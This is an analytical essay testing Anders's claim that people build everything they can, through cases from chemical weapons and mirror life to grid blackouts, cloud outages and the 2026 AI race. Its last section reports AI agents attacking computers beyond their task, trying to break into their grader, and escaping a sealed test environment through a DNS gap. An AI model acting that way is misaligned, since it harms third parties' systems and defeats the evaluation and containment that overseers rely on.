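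This restraint needed no inspectors, because each side would have noticed at once if the other had started using gas, even though neither knew what the other had stockpiled. The restraint ended with the situation that had produced it, and in the 1980s Iraq used gas against Iran and against its own Kurdish population. A convention that prohibits possession and allows inspections took effect in 1997. In 2023 the United States destroyed the last stocks that any member had declared, although Syria had used gas against its own people in the meantime.

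It is much harder to check whether a country has biological weapons. On 25 November 1969 President Nixon renounced them, and the United States destroyed its stocks over the next few years without asking for anything in return. American tests in the Pacific had suggested that the weapons would work. Nixon's advisers thought that biological weapons added little for a country with hydrogen bombs, and that developing them would show poorer countries how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction.

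The Soviet Union expanded its biological weapons programme after signing the convention against such weapons, although it also had hydrogen bombs and by the same reasoning should have given the programme up. It did so partly because some of its officials believed that the Americans were still secretly working on theirs. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed bad meat, and Russia admitted the truth only in 1992. Since the two governments judged the same weapons so differently, one cannot tell from the technology alone whether it offers an advantage. But neither government used its biological weapons in a war during these decades.

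### Clones, edited babies and a supersonic airliner

When Anders wrote that he did not know whether anyone had already cloned a human being, the question was in the news. In 1978 the American journalist David Rorvik published a book about a millionaire who supposedly had himself cloned. A court later declared the book a hoax. Scottish scientists produced Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell, in 1996. Many countries then banned cloning human beings. In 2018 a Chinese laboratory announced two cloned monkeys, the only survivors from 79 embryos placed in 21 surrogate mothers.

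Nobody has shown that a cloned human being exists. Refusing to clone people has been easy, because most people who want children have other ways of having them, and the monkey cloning of 2018 suggests that many pregnancies would fail. The lack of a known human clone doesn't yet refute Anders. If the monkeys were the first good evidence that the method could work in humans, a thirty-year limit would not expire until 2048.

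At a summit on gene editing in December 2015, scientists declared that it would be irresponsible to edit embryos for pregnancy before questions of safety and public consent had been answered. In November 2018 the Chinese researcher He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited to try to protect them from HIV. A third child was born later. Other scientists condemned him almost unanimously, and a court sentenced him to three years in prison. Social disapproval had stopped nearly everyone who could have done the experiment, but one ambitious person with a laboratory could still do it. His action supports Anders's forecast, but not the idea that people feel a duty to make everything that is feasible, because he had to hide his work from colleagues who felt a duty not to do it.

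In 1963 President Kennedy announced that the United States would build a supersonic airliner to compete with Concorde, which Britain and France were already developing. Opponents objected to the cost, the sonic boom and possible damage to the ozone layer. One of the most effective groups was the Citizens League Against the Sonic Boom, which the physicist William Shurcliff ran from his home. Supporters warned that the country would lose its lead in aviation, but in March 1971 both houses of Congress voted to stop funding the project, after the government had spent about a billion dollars.

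Only 14 Concordes ever carried airline passengers, the last of them in 2003, while Boeing sold its slower 747 all over the world. The Americans had refused to build supersonic airliners even though they believed them valuable, and the aircraft turned out to be worth little. Anders can cite this case because somebody did build and use such an aircraft, and the constructivists can cite it because opponents kept one country from building one. The American refusal may not last, since President Trump ordered the aviation authority in June 2025 to lift its ban on supersonic flight over land.

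### Mirror life

Biologists began to reject mirror life before anyone could make it. Many molecules can exist in two forms that mirror each other like a left and a right hand. Living things build their proteins and DNA almost entirely from one form of each building block, and a mirror bacterium would be made of the opposite forms. Immune systems recognise intruders largely by the shape of their molecules, so they might fail to detect such a bacterium. The viruses and microbes that prey on ordinary bacteria might also be unable to attack it.

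In February 2019, about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met in Virginia to suggest research for the US National Science Foundation. *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (Ornes, 2026) quotes one of them, John Glass, as saying that everybody thought mirror bacteria were "cool". Two grants totaling nearly $4 million followed. The researchers were to "design, construct, and safely deploy synthetic mirror cells" (Congressional Research Service, 2025).

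Nobody at the meeting was an immunologist. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had begun to look into the danger of mirror cells, and in 2022 he took his worries to the microbiologist David Relman, hoping that Relman would find a mistake. Relman asked specialists in other fields, who found none either. A growing group then spent months trying to refute the idea that mirror cells would threaten all life. In December 2024 the group published a warning in *Science* with a 299-page technical report. The group included Glass and Kate Adamala, who had shared in the 2019 funding.

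This is strong evidence against a duty to make whatever can be made. The biologists had found the project "technically sweet", in Oppenheimer's phrase, but gave it up when they understood the danger. However, they could not yet have made mirror life. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein 2026) puts its possible creation ten to thirty years away, and the molecular biologist Ting Zhu told Ornes that it is far beyond present-day science.

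Funders have done more than governments so far. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, for instance, has announced that it will not fund research leading to a mirror microbe. UNESCO's bioethics committee has recommended a worldwide moratorium. Ireland (2026) reports in *Danger in the mirror* that the major scientific bodies had not imposed one, which disappointed Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposes a code of conduct and voluntary promises by scientists and funders as a step towards stronger government action.

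The dispute is mostly about where to stop. In the National Academies presentation *Mirror life* (2025), some of the scientists who gave the warning expect little practical benefit from mirror bacteria, so little would be lost by giving them up. Separate mirror molecules are more useful because the body breaks them down slowly, so they could make longer-lasting drugs. A UN advisory board considers the risks of such molecules low, according to the United Nations University (UNU). Adamala would stop before anyone builds a mirror ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins, because she thinks the remaining steps to a living cell would be fairly simple. Zhu wants to use mirror ribosomes to produce medicines, so a refusal that includes them would mean giving up that use.

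Some scientists also doubt the danger. Ornes reports the objection that certain sugars already occur in both mirror-image forms, even in germs, and that the immune system recognises both. Fady thinks laboratories could test part of the question without making progress towards creating mirror life.

An arms race over mirror bacteria would make little sense. A country that suspects its rival of building missiles has a reason to build its own, but a second mirror bacterium would protect nobody from the first. In *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) therefore want the United States to promise not to make one, even if it suspects others of trying, and to work with China on collective restraint. They worry about people who disbelieve the warnings or imagine they could control such an organism as a weapon. The materials are available around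 the world, and there may be few early signs that somebody is close to making one.

Anders's argument that having a weapon is already using it fits mirror bacteria better than it fits the hydrogen bomb. Somebody has to fire a bomb, but a mirror bacterium could escape from a laboratory and multiply without anyone deciding to use it, so people would have to refuse to make the first one.

### Collecting refusals

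Matthijs Maas, a researcher in AI governance, has looked for refusals more systematically. In Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), he lists technologies that people delayed, dropped or never built although they seemed promising. They include radioactive "death dust", nuclear-powered aircraft, a Soviet computer network and most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states started or considered. English investors avoided mechanical sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed Parliament had outlawed them. Maas has said elsewhere that his full list has about 160 candidates, many of which need further study.

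Some of Maas's examples are doubtful. He counts a 250-year Japanese ban on firearms, although Japanese gunsmiths never stopped making them. He also lists Project West Ford, an American plan to put hundreds of millions of copper needles into orbit to reflect radio signals. But the Americans did launch the needles in 1963, and lost interest because communications satellites worked better. He attributes the decline of early electric cars to the masculine image of petrol engines, but their heavy batteries and short range are a simpler explanation, and electric cars have since come back.

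The *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* of the research group AI Impacts covers a narrower kind of case, in which somebody could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but gave it up because of harm that would not directly affect them. This definition excludes the gas of the Second World War, because Churchill's advisers feared German gas attacks on their own side. The group's founder, Katja Grace, wanted to challenge the habit of treating a slowdown of AI as not even worth trying. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Matuschak summarises her essay as saying that people who work on AI have come to think this way.

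Korzekwa (2023), in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*, discusses geoengineering, nuclear power and human challenge trials, three of the project's cases. Geoengineering includes spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight. He estimates that it could bring $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year in benefits and cost a thousandth as much. In human challenge trials, researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. Such trials might have brought Covid vaccines into use more than a month earlier.

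If these estimates are even roughly right, people have refused things of enormous value. But Korzekwa doubts whether the people who refused were tempted. A vaccine company would have earned little of what the world would have gained from an earlier vaccine, and no oil company could have charged for a cooler planet. He calls this the main reason to question whether the cases show strong resistance. They are better evidence that few people will build something when its benefits are spread over everyone.

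Korzekwa also explains how a refusal can sustain itself. Until about 1970, nuclear plants became cheaper as companies built more of them. Then regulation and protest reduced the number of new plants, so engineers learned less, and plants stayed too expensive to compete in many places. In *Knowing Machines*, MacKenzie (1996) describes the same effect in technologies that people adopt. Early adoption attracts money and experience, so a technology may become the best as a result, even if it wasn't at the start. A technology that people refuse for thirty years may end up worse than it could have been.

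Other refusals depend on a few respected people. For years climate scientists avoided research on geoengineering. In 2006 the Nobel laureate Paul Crutzen took it seriously in a published article, and within two years the number of papers on the subject had grown more than twentyfold.

None of these collections can show how often people refuse. Maas points out that refusals are easy to miss because unbuilt inventions end up as footnotes, if anyone recorded them at all. But he and AI Impacts went looking for restraint, and the AI Impacts researchers found candidates by brainstorming and asking around, so their cases aren't a fair sample either. A better method would start with a list made before the outcomes were known. In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener named a hundred innovations that they thought very likely by 2000. When Richard Albright had experts check the list in 2002,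 they judged that fewer than half of the forecasts had come true in time. Most of the failures were probably too difficult or too expensive, so even this list provides little evidence about refusal.

### Whether people could forget the bomb

Many people share Anders's belief that nobody can unlearn how to make nuclear weapons, but MacKenzie and his colleague Graham Spinardi argue that it is partly wrong.

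MacKenzie and Spinardi distinguish explicit knowledge, which people can write down, from tacit knowledge, which they can pass on only by demonstration and practice. Nobody learns to ride a bicycle from a manual, for example. Textbooks of nuclear physics will survive, but the skills of the people who design and build bombs may not. MacKenzie and Spinardi think that if nobody did this work for about two generations, the next builders could not simply copy old plans and would have to invent the bomb again.

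Mackenzie and Spinardi, in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, draw part of their evidence from the first bomb. The physicist Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join the laboratory at Los Alamos because he thought designing the weapon would be too easy. The work eventually needed several thousand people, many of whom worked on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated. In June 1945 the spy Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, but Soviet physicists still took four years to copy it. The British also took longer than the Americans had, although some of them had worked on the original.

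The two sociologists also interviewed nearly fifty current and former members of American weapons laboratories. The designers used computer programs of up to a million lines but insisted that the programs could not replace human judgement. Only a few dozen people in the country had full experience.

The Soviet example is weaker evidence than it seems, because the bomb builders had to wait for plutonium, and the country's first production reactor started only in 1948. An American experiment also counts against the argument. In 1964 the Livermore laboratory asked young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from public sources. By 1967 they had a design that the laboratory's experts thought would work. But they did not have to build the bomb, and tacit skill matters most in the building.

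Later events supported MacKenzie and Spinardi. Around 2000 the United States wanted to refurbish one of its warheads but could no longer make one of the warhead's materials, code-named Fogbank. The factory had kept few records in the 1980s, and most of the staff had left. Engineers did not manage to produce the material again until 2008. They discovered that the old material had worked because of an impurity that their modern process removed. The original makers had apparently never known this.

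Fogbank is used in a sophisticated hydrogen bomb. Mackenzie and Spinardi admit that people willing to take short cuts might build a crude bomb fairly quickly, and the Americans were so sure of their simple uranium design that they dropped it on Hiroshima untested. Forgetting would therefore not remove the danger, but it could make a return to large arsenals slow enough for others to notice and respond. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, treats the loss of tacit knowledge as one part of "unmaking" a weapons complex, along with dissolving its institutions and changing what the weapons mean to people. Unmaking would take decades of political agreement. If it succeeded, the third industrial revolution would not have to be the final stage of human history, contrary to what Anders thought.

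### What is left of the imperative

| Case | Advantage to the user | Could others check? | Cost of waiting | Outcome by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zwentendorf | Electricity, but no military edge | Easily | Considerable | Built, never ran |
| Neutron bomb | Some, against tanks | With difficulty | Low | Built after a delay, dismantled unused |
| Gas in Europe, 1939–45 | Doubtful if the enemy replied | Use, but not stocks | Low | Hardly any use in battle |
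| Biological weapons | Small for a nuclear power | Hardly | Low | The US stopped, the Soviet Union carried on secretly |
| Human cloning | None | With difficulty | Very low | No confirmed case |
| Edited babies | Small so far | With difficulty | Low for most families | Three children in China |
| American supersonic airliner | Smaller than its backers thought | Easily | Low, as it turned out | The US stopped, others built it |
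| Mirror bacteria | None that anyone could control | With difficulty | Low, unless it includes mirror ribosomes | Not made |

In most of these cases, waiting meant giving up little. Zwentendorf is the main exception, and Austria could accept the loss because no neighbour could use reactors to conquer it. Verification matters most when each side suspects the other of cheating, as the Soviet biological programme shows. Where one person can act alone, as He Jiankui did, even agreement among nearly all experts may not be enough to prevent it.

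None of the eight offered a large and lasting military advantage, so they don't include the hardest kind of case. Nuclear weapons do offer one, but most of the states that considered building them stopped. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them around 1990, when the Cold War was ending and its white government was about to lose power. But nine states have nuclear weapons today, so many governments can refuse a technology without preventing others from making it. Maas thinks restraint would be harder still with AI, because it brings profits at every stage and many organisations are developing it.

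Anders's claim that people make everything they can is false, even if we allow them decades to do it. In 1954 Teller proposed a hydrogen bomb with a yield of ten gigatons, about 670,000 times that of the Hiroshima bomb. Designers knew how to add stages to a hydrogen bomb, and in 1961 the Soviet Union exploded a 50-megaton bomb that could have been twice as powerful. More than seventy years after Teller's proposal, nobody has built the ten-gigaton bomb, because several smaller bombs do more damage for the same effort.

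A weaker version of the imperative holds. If a technology is expected to bring a large advantage, waiting would leave a competitor far behind, and rivals cannot see whether the others have given it up, somebody will probably make it. This is a forecast about competitors that implies no duty, and it covers only making the technology, not using it. Governments built neutron warheads and hydrogen bombs, then kept them for decades or destroyed them without ever firing them in a war. Anders offered weapons as proof that people must use whatever they have made, but these two are clear exceptions.

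## Do machines merge into one system?

Anders expected machines to keep merging until only one was left. His critics expect them to separate as well as merge. Winner thought large organisations would resist absorption. Engineers or governments may also divide a system that has become too risky or that makes them dependent on a rival.

Whether machines merge into one system depends on what counts as merging. Two machines may share a power supply, so that both stop when it fails. They may run the same software, so that one fault affects both even if neither needs the other. They may also be under the same control or serve the same purpose. When Anders counted a washing machine and a power station as one machine, he meant merger through a shared power supply. But everything in the world has a function in his total machine, so it also requires shared control and a shared purpose. A shared power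 supply alone is little evidence of such a system, since a burglar's drill and the alarm it sets off may run on the same current.

### Two networks that need each other

The strongest theoretical support for Anders comes from physics. In *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks*, Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues (2009) studied pairs of networks such as a power grid and the computers that control it. The computers need electricity and the power stations need instructions, so a failure in either network can bring down the other.

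Suppose there are six stations and six computers, with each set numbered 1 to 6. Each station and the computer with the same number need each other to work. Cables join the stations in the row 1–2–3–4–5–6 and the computers in the row 4–1–5–2–6–3. A station or computer works only while it is connected to at least one other in its own network and belongs to the largest connected group left there.

Now station 3 breaks down. Stations 1 and 2 lose their connection to the larger group, stations 4, 5 and 6, and stop. Computers 1, 2 and 3 therefore lose power. Computers 4, 5 and 6 still have power, but no two are neighbours in their row, so each is isolated and useless. With no working computers to control them, stations 4, 5 and 6 stop too, and nothing is left running. If the stations had not needed the computers, half of them would have kept running.

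Real networks have more connections than this. Buldyrev and colleagues calculated how many random node failures very large networks with random links can withstand, where the nodes are the stations or computers. If each node has four links on average, a single network keeps a connected core until three quarters of its nodes have failed. Two networks that depend on each other lose theirs after about 39 percent have failed. To keep a connected core, the average number of links per node multiplied by the surviving share of nodes must be above 1 for a single network and above about 2.46 for an interdependent pair.

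The core of a single network shrinks gradually to nothing as the initial failure grows. In the pair with four links per node, the core still contains about 31 percent of the nodes at the threshold, but a slightly larger initial failure leaves none. The collapse is sudden because each round of failures in one network starts another round in the other. These rounds shrink and die out if the initial failure is small enough, but past the threshold they continue until nothing works.

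The model assumes that every node stops as soon as its partner does, which is not true of a computer with a battery. Three of the same physicists later showed that the collapse becomes gradual again if few enough nodes depend on the other network. Their result is a good argument for the emergency reserves that Anders recommended.

### The blackout in Spain and Portugal

On 28 April 2025, at 12:33 p.m., the power failed throughout mainland Spain and Portugal. The *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), the official investigation published by the association of European grid operators (ENTSO-E), found several causes. The trouble in Spain was excessive voltage, whereas New York's 1965 blackout was due to a lack of power.

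Voltage tends to rise on lines that carry little power, and power plants are supposed to help hold it down. Many Spanish wind and solar plants did not respond to changes in voltage, and some conventional plants did less than the rules required. Operators had to manually switch on the coils that lower the voltage and could not connect all of them in time. Spain also let its main lines run at up to 435 kilovolts, compared with 420 in Portugal, so there was little margin before plants disconnected to protect themselves.

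At 12:32:57 plants producing 355 megawatts disconnected near Granada. Within twenty seconds Spain lost another 1,655 megawatts in the south and west. The disconnected plants had been helping to hold the voltage down, so it rose further and more plants disconnected. Automatic devices cut off customers to save the rest of the grid, but that remedies a shortage of power and could not stop the voltage from rising.

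No power plant in Portugal had disconnected before 12:33:18, yet the whole country lost power along with Spain. France lost power only briefly in a small area near the border, because the alternating-current lines from Spain to France and Morocco disconnected at 12:33:21. People elsewhere in Europe noticed nothing. According to the engineering website Digital Substation, restoring power took 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain, and France and Morocco helped by sending electricity back across the border.

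Portugal's experience supports Anders's thesis that a part is in more danger the larger the machine it belongs to, but France's counts against the idea that merged machines cannot be separated again. The generators of continental Europe normally turn in step, as if they were one machine, but automatic switches can divide that machine within seconds. The panel responded to the failure as experts had before, by asking for a better-integrated system, this time with closer coordination among grid operators and power plants.

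### The same fault everywhere at once

Computers that share software can fail together even if they do not depend on each other. The American company CrowdStrike makes security software that many airlines, banks and hospitals use. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes a routine update that the company sent to computers running Windows on 19 July 2024. A faulty file caused a memory error that crashed the computers. The company withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but by then more than eight million machines had crashed, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*. Technicians had to repair many of them one at a time. CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident Root Cause Analysis* (2024) reports that about 99 percent of installations of the affected type were back online by 29 July.

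Anders's emergency reserves would not have helped here, because a spare computer with the same software would have crashed too. A reserve against this kind of failure must differ from the machine it replaces. CrowdStrike's *Technical Details on Today’s Outage* notes that computers running Linux or macOS were not affected.

Even a precaution can cause a failure. DynamoDB is a database service run by AWS, Amazon's cloud division. Programs find it through DNS, the internet's address book. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, three independent copies of a program kept the database's DNS entry up to date, so that one could fail without harm. On 19 October 2025, one copy fell behind and replaced a newer list of addresses with an old one. Another copy, which was clearing out old lists, deleted that list and left the entry empty. The automatic system could not repair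 it.

Engineers restored the addresses in less than three hours. But the system for starting new servers, which also relied on the database, had such a large backlog that it got stuck. Recovery took until the following afternoon. heise online's *AWS Outage* reports that the messaging service Signal was unavailable for hours.

AWS divides its cloud into regions, partly to stop a fault in one from spreading to the others. The division mostly worked, and even in northern Virginia, where the trouble began, servers already running kept working. However, some customers of another data service could not run queries in any region for about an hour and a half, because a program still checked their identity in Virginia.

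Microsoft's email service failed on 12 November 2026. The company's *Post Incident Report* (2026) attributes the failure to a hidden Windows defect that appeared when maintenance, diverted traffic and peak hours in North America coincided. When servers stopped responding, the system automatically redirected their traffic, much as the load had moved to the remaining lines in 1965. A system meant to contain the damage also failed, as Endicott (2026) reports in *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm*.

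Within a week, the American aviation authority grounded all flights in the country, and Apple and the bank Chase also had failures. *‘The whole internet screams at once’* (Gioino, 2026) quotes a researcher who found "nothing really linking the outages", though they looked like a single breakdown. He works for the company behind Downdetector, a website that collects complaints about outages. Its American and British figures, excluding the pandemic years, show outages becoming less frequent since about 2022. So shared systems may be making the worst failures larger without making failures more common, as happened when power companies first connected their stations.

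### Many services, few AI models

Firms that rely on the same AI model may also share its mistakes. In 2021 Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed that a shared method of scoring people can look best to each user and still leave society worse off. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises this result. Two employers, for example, may each choose better with an accurate program than by their own judgement. But if both use it, they overlook the same good applicants, some of whom a second opinion would have found.

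Buying models from different companies may do little to prevent shared mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Random guesses would have matched a third of the time. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

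Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each firm used a randomly chosen model to select a quarter of the applicants for interview. With twenty firms, about 20 percent of applicants got no interviews. If the firms had picked applicants at random, the figure would have been about 0.3 percent. That comparison exaggerates the problem, because competent human recruiters would also agree that some applicants can't do the job.

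Shared forecasting errors are similarly hard to interpret. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions about future events and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 means the errors rose and fell exactly together. But when something unlikely happens, all sensible forecasters are wrong in the same direction, so even independent forecasters' errors would be somewhat correlated.

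Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, tried to correct for this kind of effect. When they allowed for some questions being harder than others, much of the unexplained agreement between models disappeared. But they had to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers, so if all the models share a blind spot, the method classifies the question as hard. When they examined only OpenAI's models, which probably have a lot in common, they found hardly any unexplained agreement. It reappeared as they added other companies' models. The method therefore works worst where the models are most alike, and it remains unclear how much the leading models share beyond finding the same questions hard.

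### Where people keep systems apart

In February 2025 Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the power grid they had shared with Russia, ran on their own for a day, and then joined the European grid. Ukraine had made the same change in 2022. These countries chose which grid to join for political reasons, even if, as Anders could say, they only moved from one large machine to another.

Texas keeps its grid largely separate from the rest of the United States, originally to let its power companies avoid federal regulation. When a severe freeze left more than four million homes without power in February 2021, the state could import very little electricity. Isolating a grid can therefore be as dangerous as connecting it to others, yet Texas kept its grid separate afterward.

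The largest division is between the United States and China. Since October 2022 the American government has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, although it has tightened and loosened the rules several times. China has supported its own chipmakers, and in 2023 it told operators of important infrastructure to stop buying from the American memory manufacturer Micron. Huawei lost access to Google's services in 2019 and developed its own operating system, newer versions of which no longer run Android apps. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their models in China, and Chinese companies have built their own. The separation had an unplanned benefit during the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, when Chinese airlines and banks kept working because few of them used the company's software.

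The division between Chinese and American AI is incomplete. Chinese laboratories have trained many models on American chips, and some American companies build products on Chinese models. The two countries may also be developing very similar technology, as Anders expected of East and West. But similarity would not make their technology a single system, and both governments want to avoid depending on technology that the other country could switch off.

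Many of the Chinese models have open weights, which means anyone can download the numbers that make up the trained model. A clinic that runs such a model on its own computer can keep using it when the internet fails or the maker withdraws it, as cars with petrol in their tanks kept going in 1965. But all the copies have the original's faults. Kim and colleagues found that two models with the same underlying architecture gave the same wrong answer about 8 percentage points more often than otherwise comparable pairs. Users of local copies have a protection that CrowdStrike's customers lacked, because nobody can change all the copies in a single morning.

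### Connected without a common purpose

Connecting machines does not give them the single purpose that Anders described. *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* reports that Microsoft's outage in November 2026 affected police departments, schools, governments, OpenAI and Anthropic (Haranas, 2026). The two AI companies were competing even though they used the same supplier. Even countries at war can share a system. Russian gas flowed through Ukrainian pipelines for almost three years after the 2022 invasion, until Ukraine let the contract expire. Shared infrastructure can also become a target, as when drones hit Amazon's data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026.

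Anders could answer that the only purpose of the total machine is to keep running, which all its users want. But users who agree on that can still be in conflict over other things.

Machines have moved further toward shared control than toward a shared purpose. CrowdStrike could alter millions of computers within minutes, and AWS switched off a faulty automatic system worldwide after its own outage. This control belongs to particular companies, which governments can regulate and customers can leave, though leaving may be expensive.

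The ninth of Anders's ten theses, that bigger machines are not always better, fits these cases best, but size is only part of the problem. The European grid is far larger than the one that failed in 1965, yet the 2025 blackout hardly spread beyond the Pyrenees because the grid could separate in time. With software, size matters less than whether the parts differ and whether they all change at once.

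Anders also assumed that planners would decide how large a system should be. Power grid operators can study this question together. But no planner decided how many hospitals should install CrowdStrike's software, or how many employers should use the same model to read job applications. Each buyer may have had good reasons, but could not easily see how many others had made the same choice.

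## Does anyone steer the AI race?

Artificial intelligence meets every condition under which somebody will probably build a technology. Companies and governments expect a large advantage from it, whoever waits may fall far behind, and rivals cannot easily tell whether others are holding back. Unusually, several of the people leading its development have also publicly asked to slow down.

The rival views predict different behaviour from these people. If Anders is right, they will talk as if they were in charge and then do whatever the technology seems to require. If competition drives the race, they will sincerely want to slow down but will do little until the others join them. If capital drives it, they will show restraint only until it starts to reduce revenue.

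### Why the companies wanted to slow down

In July 2026, in an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents attacked computers that nobody had told them to attack. The agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks on their own, also tried to break into the program that was grading them. Dario Amodei, who heads OpenAI's rival Anthropic, took this as a warning to the whole industry. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he feared that such a swarm could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. He was also concerned that AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI, which researchers call recursive self-improvement.

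On 28 July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the American government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They had examined their work, as Anders advised, but they appealed to a government instead of refusing to continue, which makes sense if competition is the problem. Amodei borrowed the letter's title for his essay in September.

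### Two pauses at OpenAI

OpenAI had already stopped some of its work. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results, for the latest models intended for release. The company's largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold for longer, and many other jobs waited until engineers had moved them to safer computers. New monitoring used roughly a fifth as much computing power as the models it monitored.

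The August pause only briefly delayed the release of OpenAI's next big model. By 11 September the company had launched GPT-6 Astra, and so many people were using it that OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*). At a staff meeting around that time, OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, discussed a voluntary pause that rival companies would join.

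The second pause came before any such agreement. On 20 September an agent tasked with finding information tried and failed to reach a search engine from its sealed test environment. It then found a gap in the filtering of DNS requests and used it to contact a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*. The Beijing newspaper 北京商报 reports in *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) that the pause applied only to internal development, while ChatGPT and the paid service for programmers kept running. OpenAI abandoned the training run in which the escape happened and planned a new one.

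On 28 September the company also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. One of its safety managers said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" because it had become more persistent at its tasks and OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour (Beaumont 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). In November OpenAI introduced a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra.

Nobody forced OpenAI to do any of this, and its rivals had not agreed to stop. That counts against a strict version of the race view, but less against the model of Armstrong and colleagues, in which a leader has room to take some safety precautions. Self-interest could also easily explain the pauses. OpenAI's agents had been causing accidents on other people's computers, and a factory also stops the line after an accident. Marxists could add that revenue kept coming in, and that OpenAI had more customers than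 it could handle and could use chips not needed for training to serve them. The delayed model is a better counterexample to their view, though a model that exceeds its instructions would also have been a poor product.

Some of the changes outlasted the pauses. The strongest models are now trained without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes that developers should have to document why a run is safe before continuing it. OpenAI wants this documentation to become as rigorous as the safety cases of aviation or nuclear power, but describes this as a goal it has not yet reached. If OpenAI keeps to such a rule when a rival is about to overtake it, that will be stronger evidence of steering than a pause after an escape.

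### What Anthropic gave up and what it kept

In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. It dropped its unilateral commitments to pause in February 2026, adopting the race view's reasoning that if careful developers stopped alone, less careful ones would set the pace. *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (The Next Web, November 2026) describes a statement against the company that includes this decision among its complaints and that more than a thousand people had signed by late November.

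On 30 November Amodei announced two steps that Anthropic was taking alone. It had postponed its next model's pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, by at least six weeks, from November to January. It would also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make future models more capable. Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) notes that Amodei recommends that everyone wait 60 to 90 days, and attributes Anthropic's shorter wait partly to pressure from investors.

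The two figures are the closest thing to a measurement of the race. The same person, judging the same danger, thinks two or three months would be right if the law required it of every company, but commits his own company to two weeks. Competition for a lead would explain the difference, and so would the investors, who had been able to buy Anthropic's shares for less than two weeks. The waiting period slows Anthropic but need not reduce its sales, because the company can still sell the new model during those 14 days. This is roughly what one would expect on the view from capital.

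Olle Häggström, who considers the race extraordinarily dangerous, finds the offer absurd. He had compared Amodei's first essay to a proposal that a car lost in fog near the Grand Canyon should slow from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour. After reading the second essay, he revised the 50 to 85 in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026). On his optimistic assumption that six more generations of models lie between the start of full self-improvement and the point he fears, the six waiting periods add up to 12 weeks.

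*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports Amodei's argument that the six-week delay is "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He is right relative to that lead. But in September he had written that an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk. Anthropic has so far provided a small fraction of that time, and it can hardly provide the rest alone.

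Amodei also thinks that competition can improve safety, through what he calls a race to the top. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he describes asking new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices had attracted them. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practices. The mechanism is plausible for practices that job candidates can see and rivals can easily copy, but less so for a long delay, which would be hard to copy. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic races towards superintelligence in order to lead the race to the top, and so induces its rivals to run both races.

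### Contracts and competition law

Anthropic has promised to spend about $895 billion in the coming years, mostly on computing and infrastructure. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Fortune, November 2026) takes the figure from a securities filing and gives the company's revenue for that quarter as $17 billion. At that rate, the commitments equal about 13 years of revenue. They resemble what Winner called the technological imperative, in which people who depend on a technology must keep supplying what it needs. Here, however, the demand comes from suppliers holding contracts that Anthropic's managers chose to sign. The contracts do not require the company to build ever stronger models, but it will have to sell a great deal to pay for them, and customers tend to want the best model.

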